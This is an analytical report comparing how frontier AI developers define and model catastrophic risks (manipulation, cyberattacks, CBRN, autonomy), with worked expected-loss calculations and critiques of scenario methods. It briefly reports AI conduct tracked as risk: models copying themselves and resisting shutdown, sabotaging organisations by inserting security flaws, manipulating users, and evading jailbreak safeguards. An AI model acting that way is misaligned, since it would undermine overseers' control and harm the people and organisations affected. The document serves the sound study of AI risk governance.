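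In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation for why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. This reading is plausible, since propaganda usually works slowly and voters can often remove a government later. But a government that won power through manipulation might rig later elections. Mowshowitz accepted that other teams could handle moderate persuasion risks, but thought OpenAI should keep tracking the "high" level before it became a problem. OpenAI also did not make persuasion a Research Category, the group for capabilities that fail the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm.

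Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts were split. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to address persuasion in the company's terms of service. He said the risk was hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with weapons. Persuasion can also do good. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT have found that conversations with chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their guidelines just as their models came close to creating them.

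The subject returned in May 2026 as the "harmful manipulation" category in OpenAI's compliance framework. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it, although it sets three each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for those other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing before release.

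That may be right, but OpenAI could monitor for manipulation and also set a threshold for it. It published its loss-of-control tiers even though it calls most of them exploratory. Without a threshold, the company's public position on manipulation is less specific than it was in 2023, when readers could look up how persuasive a model had to be before OpenAI would hold it back.

OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Models should now help users "make their own decisions", which is directly relevant to manipulation. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

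### Maynard's "safety differential"

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 preprint from Future of Being Human, compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It opens with the persuasion case. Andrew Maynard, an academic who works on risk innovation, drafted a first version with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, then spent three days rewriting it himself.

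Maynard argues that four filters determine which risks companies keep in the frameworks they write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Risks that these filters exclude can become "orphan risks", which receive less attention than their importance to society might justify. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". His main example is harmful manipulation, which companies describe where the law requires disclosure but most leave out of their own frameworks.

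OpenAI lists measurability and severity among its criteria, which clearly supports the first two filters. The best evidence for measurability is its 2025 decision to move nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked group to the research group, even though it thought nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe. It explained that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would also face physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material.

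The other two filters are inferences about motive, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists auditability or competitive cost as a criterion. The evidence for competitive cost is mixed. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked whether OpenAI had dropped persuasion because it was chasing revenue, but offered no proof. But OpenAI has kept cybersecurity on its list at considerable expense. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of model training. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. This is weak evidence against the cost filter, though, because OpenAI could hardly have stopped tracking cybersecurity a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face.

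Maynard says regulators in California and the EU influenced the new list. For manipulation, the influence came almost entirely from the EU. California's SB 53 does not mention manipulation, and its definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most cases. Regulators also choose which risks to cover. Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU code had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final code, published that July, requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. Without that requirement, OpenAI might have had no legal reason to bring the subject back.

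The gap can also look narrower than it is to a reader who compares the names of risks but not their thresholds. When OpenAI announced the compliance framework, it described it as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The framework includes nuclear risks under CBRN, but the two higher CBRN tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats, so nuclear risk has no threshold of its own. Neither does manipulation, which the framework also names.

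Maynard also says that after April 2025 OpenAI handled persuasion through internal measures with no published thresholds, no responses fixed in advance and no versioned public record. The first two points hold up well. The third needs a qualification, because OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec. Readers can use these to follow changes in what the company wants its models to do, but its investigations of misuse are much harder to follow.

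### Cyberattacks and autonomy

In the appendix on its criteria, Anthropic mentions cyberattacks only as a subject for its threat intelligence research, which monitors how people use AI in attacks and helps the company develop defences. It does not explain there why misuse for cyberattacks did not qualify as a priority threat. The history criterion may be the reason, since cyberattacks are common but have rarely killed many people.

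But Anthropic makes an exception to that criterion where there is a specific reason to expect AI to change historical patterns. In August, OpenAI disclosed that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company confirmed this in September. That looks like such a reason. The disclosure came about six months after Anthropic's report, so it can't show that the February decision was wrong at the time, but it does give Anthropic grounds to reconsider. The omission is also only partial, because the sabotage entry covers a model that inserts or exploits security flaws inside an organisation, though not a criminal who directs Claude against someone else.

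In 2023 OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. In April 2025 it split the category and continued to track only self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It moved two other abilities to its research categories: carrying out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction, and surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI said the threat models for these were not yet mature enough for full tracking.

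Autonomy returned in the compliance framework under loss of control, this time with three tiers. The autonomy case fits Maynard's argument better than the manipulation case does, because the legally required framework contains thresholds that the company's own framework lacks.

Cohere, one of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, leaves autonomy out of its framework too, although its reason is unclear.

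### The objection from present harms

Some critics think companies' writing about risk directs attention to the wrong problems. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the industry was talking about existential risk again while giving less priority to present dangers. Her main example was military technology, where AI systems "are already used to kill people". She also thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable focusing on future threats than debating surveillance, hacking or the environmental effects of data centres.

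The companies may sincerely believe that a future catastrophe deserves priority, and an expected-damage calculation could support that view. But their selection criteria make present harms easy to leave out. A war that kills thousands of people would meet OpenAI's severity threshold but could fail its "net new" test, because armies could kill that many people before frontier AI. OpenAI also designs its safeguards mainly around malicious users and misaligned models (models that act against human intentions), and a military using a model under contract with its developer fits neither category.

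Definitions differ on whether harms to individual users can be added together. Suppose conversations with a chatbot contributed to thousands of separate suicides. SB 53 would not count them together as a catastrophic risk, because it requires the deaths to come from a single incident. OpenAI's definition has no such condition, so the combined deaths could reach its threshold. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the harm was net new and whether it could measure the risk in advance.

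The companies' replies to the press did not address Shoker's point. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois noted it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The documents contain a better answer. Anthropic says catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and refers readers to its usage policy and research. Its examples include child safety, political bias, self-harm, models that encourage users' delusions, and effects on jobs. OpenAI likewise says its wider safety work covers many harms below the framework's floor, and that it studies how its products affect emotional well-being.

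This answer is reasonable for harms that come from what a model says to a user, since a company can train the model to respond differently and check whether it does. It is much weaker for military use and surveillance, which are not among Anthropic's examples. A usage policy restricts what customers may do, so it offers little protection where the company has agreed to the use. The policy also doesn't commit the company to estimating how much harm remains, which Anthropic does for each of its four priority threats.

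## What a complete risk scenario contains

Once a company has chosen a risk, it has to explain how the harm could come about. The law largely lets the company decide what that explanation contains, and researchers have not settled the matter either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best current methods.

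Other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, have worked on the same problem for decades. Their methods suggest nine things to look for in a scenario.

### The nine parts

Take an invented case in which criminals use an AI model to break into company networks and demand ransoms. A complete scenario would describe:

- the source of the risk: the ability, tendency or condition of use that makes the model dangerous, here its skill at finding weaknesses in software;
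- the actor and motive: criminal groups that want money;
- the model's contribution, or uplift: here, cheaper, more frequent or more successful break-ins;
- the steps to harm: everything that has to happen between the first use of the model and the loss;
- the safeguards at each step: what could stop the attack there, and how often it works, whether it belongs to the AI developer or the victim;
- the outcome and its scale: who suffers and how much, in a unit such as deaths or dollars;
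- the likelihood: how probable the harm is over a stated period, with and without the model;
- the uncertainty: how far the estimates could be wrong, and why;
- the evidence that would change the judgement: test results or real events that would make the company revise the scenario.

Safety frameworks concentrate on the source of the risk, because most of their thresholds are based on what a model can do. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". For example, skill at finding software flaws does no damage until someone uses it against a target with weak defences, and many people use the same skill to repair flaws.

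The actor's skill affects how much difference a model makes. A model that teaches a beginner to write malicious code may be of no use to an intelligence agency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends rating actors on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If the model itself causes the harm, as in sabotage, it takes the actor's place, and a comparison with the same event "without AI" makes little sense.

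A model can make each attempt more likely to succeed or let attackers make more attempts, and these effects can differ greatly in size. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), the models of early 2025 mainly gave attackers greater speed and scale, not breakthrough abilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a scenario still needs to cover both effects.

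Splitting a scenario into more steps gives experts narrower questions, which they find easier to answer, and shows where a safeguard would do the most good. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts may each imagine a different method when they estimate a narrow step, so the combined answer could describe an attack that none of them had in mind. A detailed sequence can also miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

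The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that cyber scenarios specify the actor, the vulnerabilities, the attack techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. A company that followed this list would describe an attack well, but could still leave out how likely the attack was and what would show the scenario to be wrong.

### Fault trees, event trees and probabilities

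Engineers developed fault trees to work backwards from a disaster. They ask what would have to go wrong for it to happen, then ask the same about each cause, and record whether the causes must occur together or one is enough. Suppose 10 per cent of companies have had a password stolen, 10 per cent have an unrepaired server, and the two are unrelated. If a break-in requires both, it is possible at 1 per cent of companies. If either is enough, it is possible at 19 per cent.

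An event tree works forwards from the first failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it succeeds. If monitoring stops half of all break-ins, and backups let half of the remaining victims recover without paying, then a quarter of break-ins end in a ransom payment. A scenario should therefore match safeguards to steps, because a general list doesn't show which safeguards would still apply after the first one failed.

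Probabilistic risk assessment attaches probabilities to trees like these and combines them into an estimate of how often a disaster will happen and how bad it will be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale example, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The parts of a complete scenario that cover likelihood, scale and uncertainty come from this tradition.

Engineers can then compare the estimate with a limit. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI developers have no limit this definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies, and every one got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

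These methods do not transfer easily to AI. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a machine might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits language models poorly, because people use them in open-ended settings, their decisions are opaque and their mistakes can be hard to spot. Attackers also adapt, unlike mechanical faults. A tree for an AI risk will therefore leave out some routes to harm, and so will any estimate based on it.

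### Meta's entry on corporate networks

Meta's safety framework is a useful test of the nine parts because it is organised around scenarios. Each entry has an outcome to prevent, a "threat scenario" that could lead to it, and examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need.

Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) includes an entry on the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. In the scenario, a model carries out the whole attack, for a purpose such as demanding a ransom or stealing a company's most valuable secrets. Meta rewrote the entry for version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaces the framework that METR listed in December 2025. Meta announced the new version on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous".

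| Part of the scenario | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Professional-level skill in difficult hacking exercises | Four example abilities, including running a whole intrusion undetected |
| Actor and motive | Ransom or theft as possible goals; no actor | The same |
| Model's contribution | Full automation, for much less than black-market prices or in a short time | A substantial contribution, for much less money or time than without frontier AI |
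| Steps to harm | Types of technique, without the full sequence | The same |
| Safeguards at each step | The target's defences as a whole: best practice | The target's defences as a whole: typical for its kind |
| Outcome and scale | A compromised network; no measure of the damage | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss"; no figures |
| Likelihood | Missing | Missing |
| Uncertainty | General remarks about the limits of testing | General remarks about testing and unforeseen threats |
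| Evidence that would change the judgement | No test scores | Test scores that lead to further testing or a higher rating |

Meta's 2026 framework is much more specific about evidence. Meta first gives a model simple hacking exercises, with ten tries at each. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high", holds back the planned deployment, and moves on to harder and more realistic tests. For example, Meta would confirm the high rating if the model completed one difficult attack on a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. An outside reader could check a published score against these numbers.

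The new wording also includes easier attacks, because a target now needs only typical security. However, the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta doesn't define "significant", so a reader can't tell whether a $5 million ransom would qualify.

Meta says it is withholding the full steps while it works out how to balance transparency and security. This is reasonable, since a detailed sequence could help an attacker. But Meta could name the kind of attacker, a minimum loss and a rough probability without helping anyone break into a network. Its chemical and biological entries already distinguish small groups with low or moderate skills from well-resourced experts.

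The scenario lacks a likelihood because Meta's ratings don't require one. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, a model reaches the high-risk threshold when its capabilities could contribute substantially to a threat scenario. Meta can apply this test without estimating how many people would try the attack or how often they would succeed. Other companies have difficulty with thresholds too, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that those for cyber risks can be challenging to set and evaluate. Without a likelihood, though, readers can't compare the scenario with other dangers or work out how much the safeguards achieve.

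### A worked calculation

Adding a likelihood to a scenario would help readers calculate the expected loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals attack companies of a certain kind 20 times a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $40 million. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × $40 million, or $40 million a year.

An AI model then becomes available that raises the success rate to 8 per cent. In the last two rows of the table, it also leads criminals to attempt 60 attacks a year.

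| Case | Attacks a year | Success rate | Expected yearly loss | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 20 | 5% | $40 million | |
| Better attacks | 20 | 8% | $64 million | $24 million |
| Better attacks, with safeguards that halve the uplift | 20 | 6.5% | $52 million | $12 million |
| Better and more frequent attacks | 60 | 8% | $192 million | $152 million |
| Better and more frequent attacks, with safeguards that halve the uplift per attempt | 60 | 6.5% | $156 million | $116 million |

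If the number of attacks stays at 20, the model's marginal contribution is $24 million a year and the safeguards reduce it to $12 million, so a company could fairly say that it had halved the risk its model added. If the number of attacks also triples, the marginal contribution is $152 million a year, and the same safeguards reduce it only to $116 million, even though they still halve the uplift per attempt.

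A disclosure that reports only the uplift per attempt would include the $24 million but omit the largest term, the $128 million from the 40 extra attacks. An honest company could easily make this mistake. It can measure success rates in a laboratory by giving the same task to people with and without the model, but it can't measure how many criminals will decide to try that way. For that, it would need evidence from outside the laboratory, such as incident reports, police data and its own records of misuse.

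The column for what the model adds assumes that no other AI model is available. A competitor's model would lower the marginal figure.

Losses can also vary from year to year around the average. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of the original 20 succeeds in a given year is about 36 per cent, so a year without losses would be little evidence for or against the $40 million estimate. With 60 attacks and an 8 per cent success rate, the chance of a year without losses is below 1 per cent, so such a year would be good evidence that the estimate based on those figures was too high.

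### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to do calculations like this with real information. Murray and colleagues' method uses similar inputs, but separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes. AI could draw in people who would not otherwise have attacked anyone and also let existing attackers work faster.

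The method begins with choosing scenarios. In cybersecurity, the team's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possible combinations, so it chose a small set based on past incidents and plausibility. It then broke each scenario into steps and estimated the risk without AI. To check that outside reviewers were paying attention, the team gave one expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which it had falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the team tested only one person.

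The team then linked the scenarios to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. It asked experts to imagine that a particular task was the hardest a model could reliably complete, and to estimate how access to that model would change each number in the scenario. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated the loss each time, which produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

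*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage compared with no AI. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical model that could complete every task in the benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Extra attackers, extra attempts, higher success rates and greater damage all contributed to the increase, so a test of success rates alone can miss much of the risk, as in the worked example.

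The numbers behind these findings are fragile. Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI invited took part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while a quantity has no upper limit. Even so, the largest term in the worked example is a quantity, the kind of estimate the experts disagreed about most.

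To cover more scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The team says that totals based on these simulated experts may be too low and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

The results also describe the AI of late 2025. OpenAI has since classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the estimates for the hypothetical stronger model may now be more relevant.

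### Dark speculation

SaferAI's method starts from a scenario, and nobody can estimate the probability of an event they haven't imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central weakness of current work on AI catastrophes, and argues that people rely too much on past disasters when they try to foresee new ones.

Their solution borrows from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In 2024 it described a bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta, specified the exact time, place and wind direction, and asked for the likely cost of property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. These details let an insurer check which of its customers are in the affected area.

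Carpenter and colleagues propose doing something similar for AI. One group would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who estimate risks to price policies, would then give each story a probability and a cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly. Over time, the stories would cover more events that nobody had imagined before.

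The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, in which total losses up to time *t* are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Here N(t) is the random number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the worked example without AI, N(t) would grow by an average of one a year and each Z would be $40 million. For a new kind of AI catastrophe, the analyst might have no data for either. The stories are meant to make reasonable estimates possible.

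The proposal could correct excessive fear as well as complacency. A vague disaster can seem likely because nobody has to explain how it would happen, but writing out the steps may show that several are improbable. The proposal also keeps the writers and the underwriters independent, because people who have invented a frightening story may not be the best judges of its probability.

*Dark Speculation* offers a formal model and a design for an institution, and draws its main conclusions from analysing the model. The insurance precedent also covers only part of the task, because the government told insurers to assume that the bomb had gone off and asked what it would cost them. Underwriters of AI risks would also have to estimate how likely the event was, which is usually harder.

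### The objection of false precision

A figure such as $192 million can look more certain than it is. Suppose the company in the worked example knew only that criminals would make between 30 and 120 attempts, with a success rate between 6 and 10 per cent. Even if every successful attack cost $40 million, the expected loss could be anywhere from $72 million to $480 million. A company that published only the middle of this range would mislead its readers.

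Multiplying probabilities as if the steps were unrelated can create a larger error. Suppose an attack has two steps and attackers complete each one half the time. If the steps are unrelated, a quarter of attacks succeed. If both depend entirely on the same skill, anyone who completes the first will complete the second, and half of attacks succeed. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models are built as if their numbers were unrelated, and that this is rarely justified. The problem grows quickly with detail, because five numbers form ten pairs that might be connected, and ten numbers form 45. SaferAI reduces this error by asking experts to estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, but the experts still have to judge the connection correctly.

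The experts may also share the same mistakes. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), they may overestimate a risk after a recent, widely reported failure. Checking estimates against past events is hard because sources disagree about how much damage attacks cause and often don't record whether AI was involved. As more criminals use AI routinely, researchers will find it harder to learn what attacks would look like without it.

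The people who build these models accept much of this criticism. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who led the work on cyberattacks, also helped to write the workshop paper. His team argues that numbers make errors easier to find. If a company predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, the error is obvious, whereas almost any outcome could fit a prediction of a "significant" rise. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may also have very different probabilities in mind without realising it.

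On balance, the objection is a reason to give ranges instead of single figures. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that places likelihood and severity in bands spanning orders of magnitude, so an assessor might say "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". A rough calculation can show that a company has left something out, such as the number of attempts, but it can't yet show that a model is safe enough to release.

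### A checklist for any disclosure

Companies sometimes have good reasons to leave parts of a scenario out of a public document, especially the detailed steps. A reader can still ask:

- Does the company name a kind of actor and a motive, or only an ability of the model?
- Does it explain the path from the model to the harm in order, at least in general terms?
- Does it match each safeguard to a step, and say how well the safeguard worked in tests?
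- Does it measure the harm in deaths, dollars or another definite unit?
- Does it give a likelihood over a stated period, both with and without the model?
- Does it count additional attackers and attempts, as well as the uplift per attempt?
- Does it give a range, and say which assumptions affect the range most?
- Does it name a test result or an event that would change its mind?
- Does it say what it has withheld, and whether a regulator or outside assessor has seen it?

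## The published scenarios compared, harm by harm

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish definitions of the harms they watch for, but the definitions often differ even where the names match. Meta counts romance scams as a cybersecurity risk, for example, while OpenAI's cyber tiers deal with break-ins and software flaws. Companies also use different words for nearly the same ability. Comparing the definitions requires checking what a model must be able to do, whom it would help, and how much damage would follow.

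Anthropic's fullest definitions are in its February 2026 risk report, OpenAI's are in its Frontier Governance Framework, and Meta's are in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Google DeepMind and xAI have replaced the editions that METR listed in December 2025. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April, and xAI's new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (2026) took effect on 30 June.

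OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for most harms. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. In April it added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Meta writes threat scenarios, Anthropic describes threats in more general terms, and xAI explains its concerns in prose.

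### Cyberattacks

The table shows whom each company expects to attack, how well defended the target is, and how much of the work the model does.

| Company and level | Attacker | Target | The model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Small organisations | "Reasonably hardened" systems, or software with useful flaws | Removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating a whole attack |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Anyone who can state a goal | Hardened systems, including critical ones | Works without human intervention |
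| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Not specified | Gives enough help to add severe expected harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not specified | Systems with security typical of their kind | Contributes substantially to a break-in |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not specified | Popular software | Finds and exploits flaws that would take an expert team a month or more |
| xAI, no level | Independent criminals and states | Computer systems and infrastructure | Works with human attackers |

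OpenAI reserves Tier 3 for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI described the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework in similar terms when it placed Astra there, so the two labels seem to refer to much the same ability.

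Google DeepMind's level depends instead on whether a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". It doesn't specify a technique or type of target, and a company can't apply it without some idea of how many people would use the model to attack.

Suppose a model can break into an ordinary company's network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, but fails against banks and power grids. Under Meta's framework, it would probably rate as high risk if the resulting losses were "significant". OpenAI would place the model in Tier 2 if the company counted as "reasonably hardened", but would not place it in Tier 3. Google DeepMind's rating would depend on the number of attacks, because a thousand modest break-ins might add up to severe harm. A fairly weak model could therefore reach Google DeepMind's level if enough criminals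 used it.

Google DeepMind's definition is therefore closer to what the public cares about, the total damage. OpenAI's is easier for an outsider to check, because a tester can give a model a hardened system to attack and see whether it succeeds. Meta combines the two approaches by describing losses in its scenarios and testing for hacking skill.

xAI is frank about present abilities. It writes that frontier models connected to suitable tools can already provide "meaningful uplift" in scouting targets, developing attacks and running campaigns. At OpenAI, a finding of "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations would put a model in Tier 2. xAI attaches no level to its statement, so the finding doesn't trigger anything beyond the safeguards it already lists, such as training models to refuse, filters and monitoring.

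xAI also focuses on attacks that models carry out "in concert with human actors". California's SB 53 mostly excludes such attacks from its definition of catastrophic risk, although xAI wrote the previous edition of its framework to comply with that law.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would require large developers to test for four categories of risk, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. One of the four categories is offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's own report had left out four months earlier.

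### Chemical and biological weapons

Every company in the comparison worries that a model could help people who now lack the means to make such weapons, but the companies describe those people differently. OpenAI's Tier 2 covers help for novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's nearly identical threshold concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes money and equipment more than knowledge.

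The difference is clearest for a trained scientist who works alone on a small budget. Google DeepMind's level covers this person because it sets no limit on skill. The scientist is not a novice in OpenAI's sense. Meta has one pair of scenarios for small groups with low or moderate skill and another for well-resourced groups with high skill, so the scientist falls between them. Anthropic's threat entry would include the scientist because it describes "individuals or small groups with limited resources", although the threshold in its policy is written for people with less training.

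OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta treat known weapons separately from new ones, while Google DeepMind has a single critical level that could include both. For new weapons the three companies require different things:

- OpenAI's Tier 3 applies if a model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the whole process for a regulated or new biological threat without human help.
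- Meta's scenario applies if a model can "meaningfully accelerate" the work of a group with extensive resources.
- Anthropic describes moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, and damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

If a model halved the time an expert team needed for a project the team could have finished without it, that would fit Meta's scenario. It might not reach OpenAI's Tier 3, because the model would have sped up the project rather than enabled it.

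Meta and OpenAI also differ on known weapons. One of Meta's outcomes covers highly skilled groups that use a model to obtain a known, high-impact weapon. OpenAI's Tier 2 concerns novices, and its Tier 3 concerns new threats or full automation. Its lowest tier includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts". On a literal reading, a model that gave experts a great deal of help with a known agent could be high risk at Meta and stay in OpenAI's bottom tier. OpenAI also makes an overall judgement from all the evidence, so it might not apply the table literally.

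#### The baseline for uplift

To measure uplift, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world "without generative AI". The two baselines are nearly the same, because few people had useful generative AI in 2021.

Meta's baseline is less clear. Its framework includes an outcome only if people could not achieve it "without access to general-purpose AI", which resembles the other two baselines. But in its definition of an uplift study, the comparison group may use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models".

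In an invented example, a company asks volunteers to complete a difficult but harmless laboratory exercise. The success rate is 10 per cent with the tools of 2021, 18 per cent with AI models already on the market, and 20 per cent with the company's new model. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 2 points against existing models. The company could report that its model doubled the success rate or that it had almost no effect, depending on which baseline it used.

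The gap can grow with each release. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by two percentage points, the rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, but a company that always compares with existing models will never find more than two points of uplift. Comparing every model with the original 10 per cent baseline would show the full ten-point increase. Meta's definition may describe only how it runs a particular experiment, not how it sets its thresholds, but readers of its results should check which comparison it made.

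Even with a fixed baseline, developers must decide how much uplift is too much. OpenAI's Tier 2 requires "meaningful" assistance and Google DeepMind's level requires harm at "severe scale". Neither phrase specifies a number of percentage points, so two companies with identical test results could reach different conclusions.

Meta gives numbers for its safeguards instead. As an example of what it would accept, it says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests related to biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. The second figure is low. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94 per cent of the time. One unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and Meta says it may raise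 the figures where a model is more capable. Still, none of the other companies gives a comparable figure in these documents that the public could challenge.

#### What "CBRN" includes

Three companies use the abbreviation CBRN, but only Google DeepMind's critical level formally covers all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI has no nuclear or radiological threshold. xAI names all four without setting a level for any of them. Anthropic's entries cover only chemical and biological weapons. Meta lists nuclear and radiological risks as "emerging" and argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is access to materials, not expert knowledge that a model could supply. OpenAI gives a similar reason, even though its category has a nuclear label and Meta's does not.

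xAI's approach to CBRN differs from the others in another way. Its models apply heightened safeguards when a user's request shows an intention to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. This makes the safeguard depend on what the user reveals, whereas a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. xAI also filters questions on CBRN topics, which could catch some users who hide their purpose.

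### Manipulation

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five developers with a published threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" by talking to people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends protecting such a model against theft as strongly as one that helps with cyberattacks, but no more strongly, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to have some defences.

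OpenAI, which sets no tiers for manipulation, seems to have different events in mind. It describes influence operations, election interference and "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". In such a campaign, a person might use a model to write thousands of posts for readers who never interact with it. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people who interact with the model directly. A chatbot that gradually persuaded its users of a dangerous belief would fit that threshold well, but OpenAI's definition only loosely, unless someone had organised it as a campaign.

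xAI names manipulation as one of its four primary risks and defines it in the same words as Google DeepMind, as the misuse of "models with high manipulative capabilities". The resemblance ends there. xAI has a separate passage on how it addresses each of the other three risks and none on manipulation. Its tests for deception and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are relevant, but it conducts them to assess loss of control.

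Meta has no manipulation category. It says harms that unfold gradually or are partly reversible may not meet its criteria, and that it handles them through other safety processes. Anthropic's four priority threats do not include manipulation of the public.

### One model under five frameworks

A hypothetical model shows how much these boundaries affect the result. It runs investment and romance scams without help, choosing victims, talking to them for months under false identities, managing tens of thousands of fake accounts and moving the money. Criminals use it to take $20,000 each from 100,000 people in a year, a total of $2 billion. The model can't break into computers, and nobody uses it for politics.

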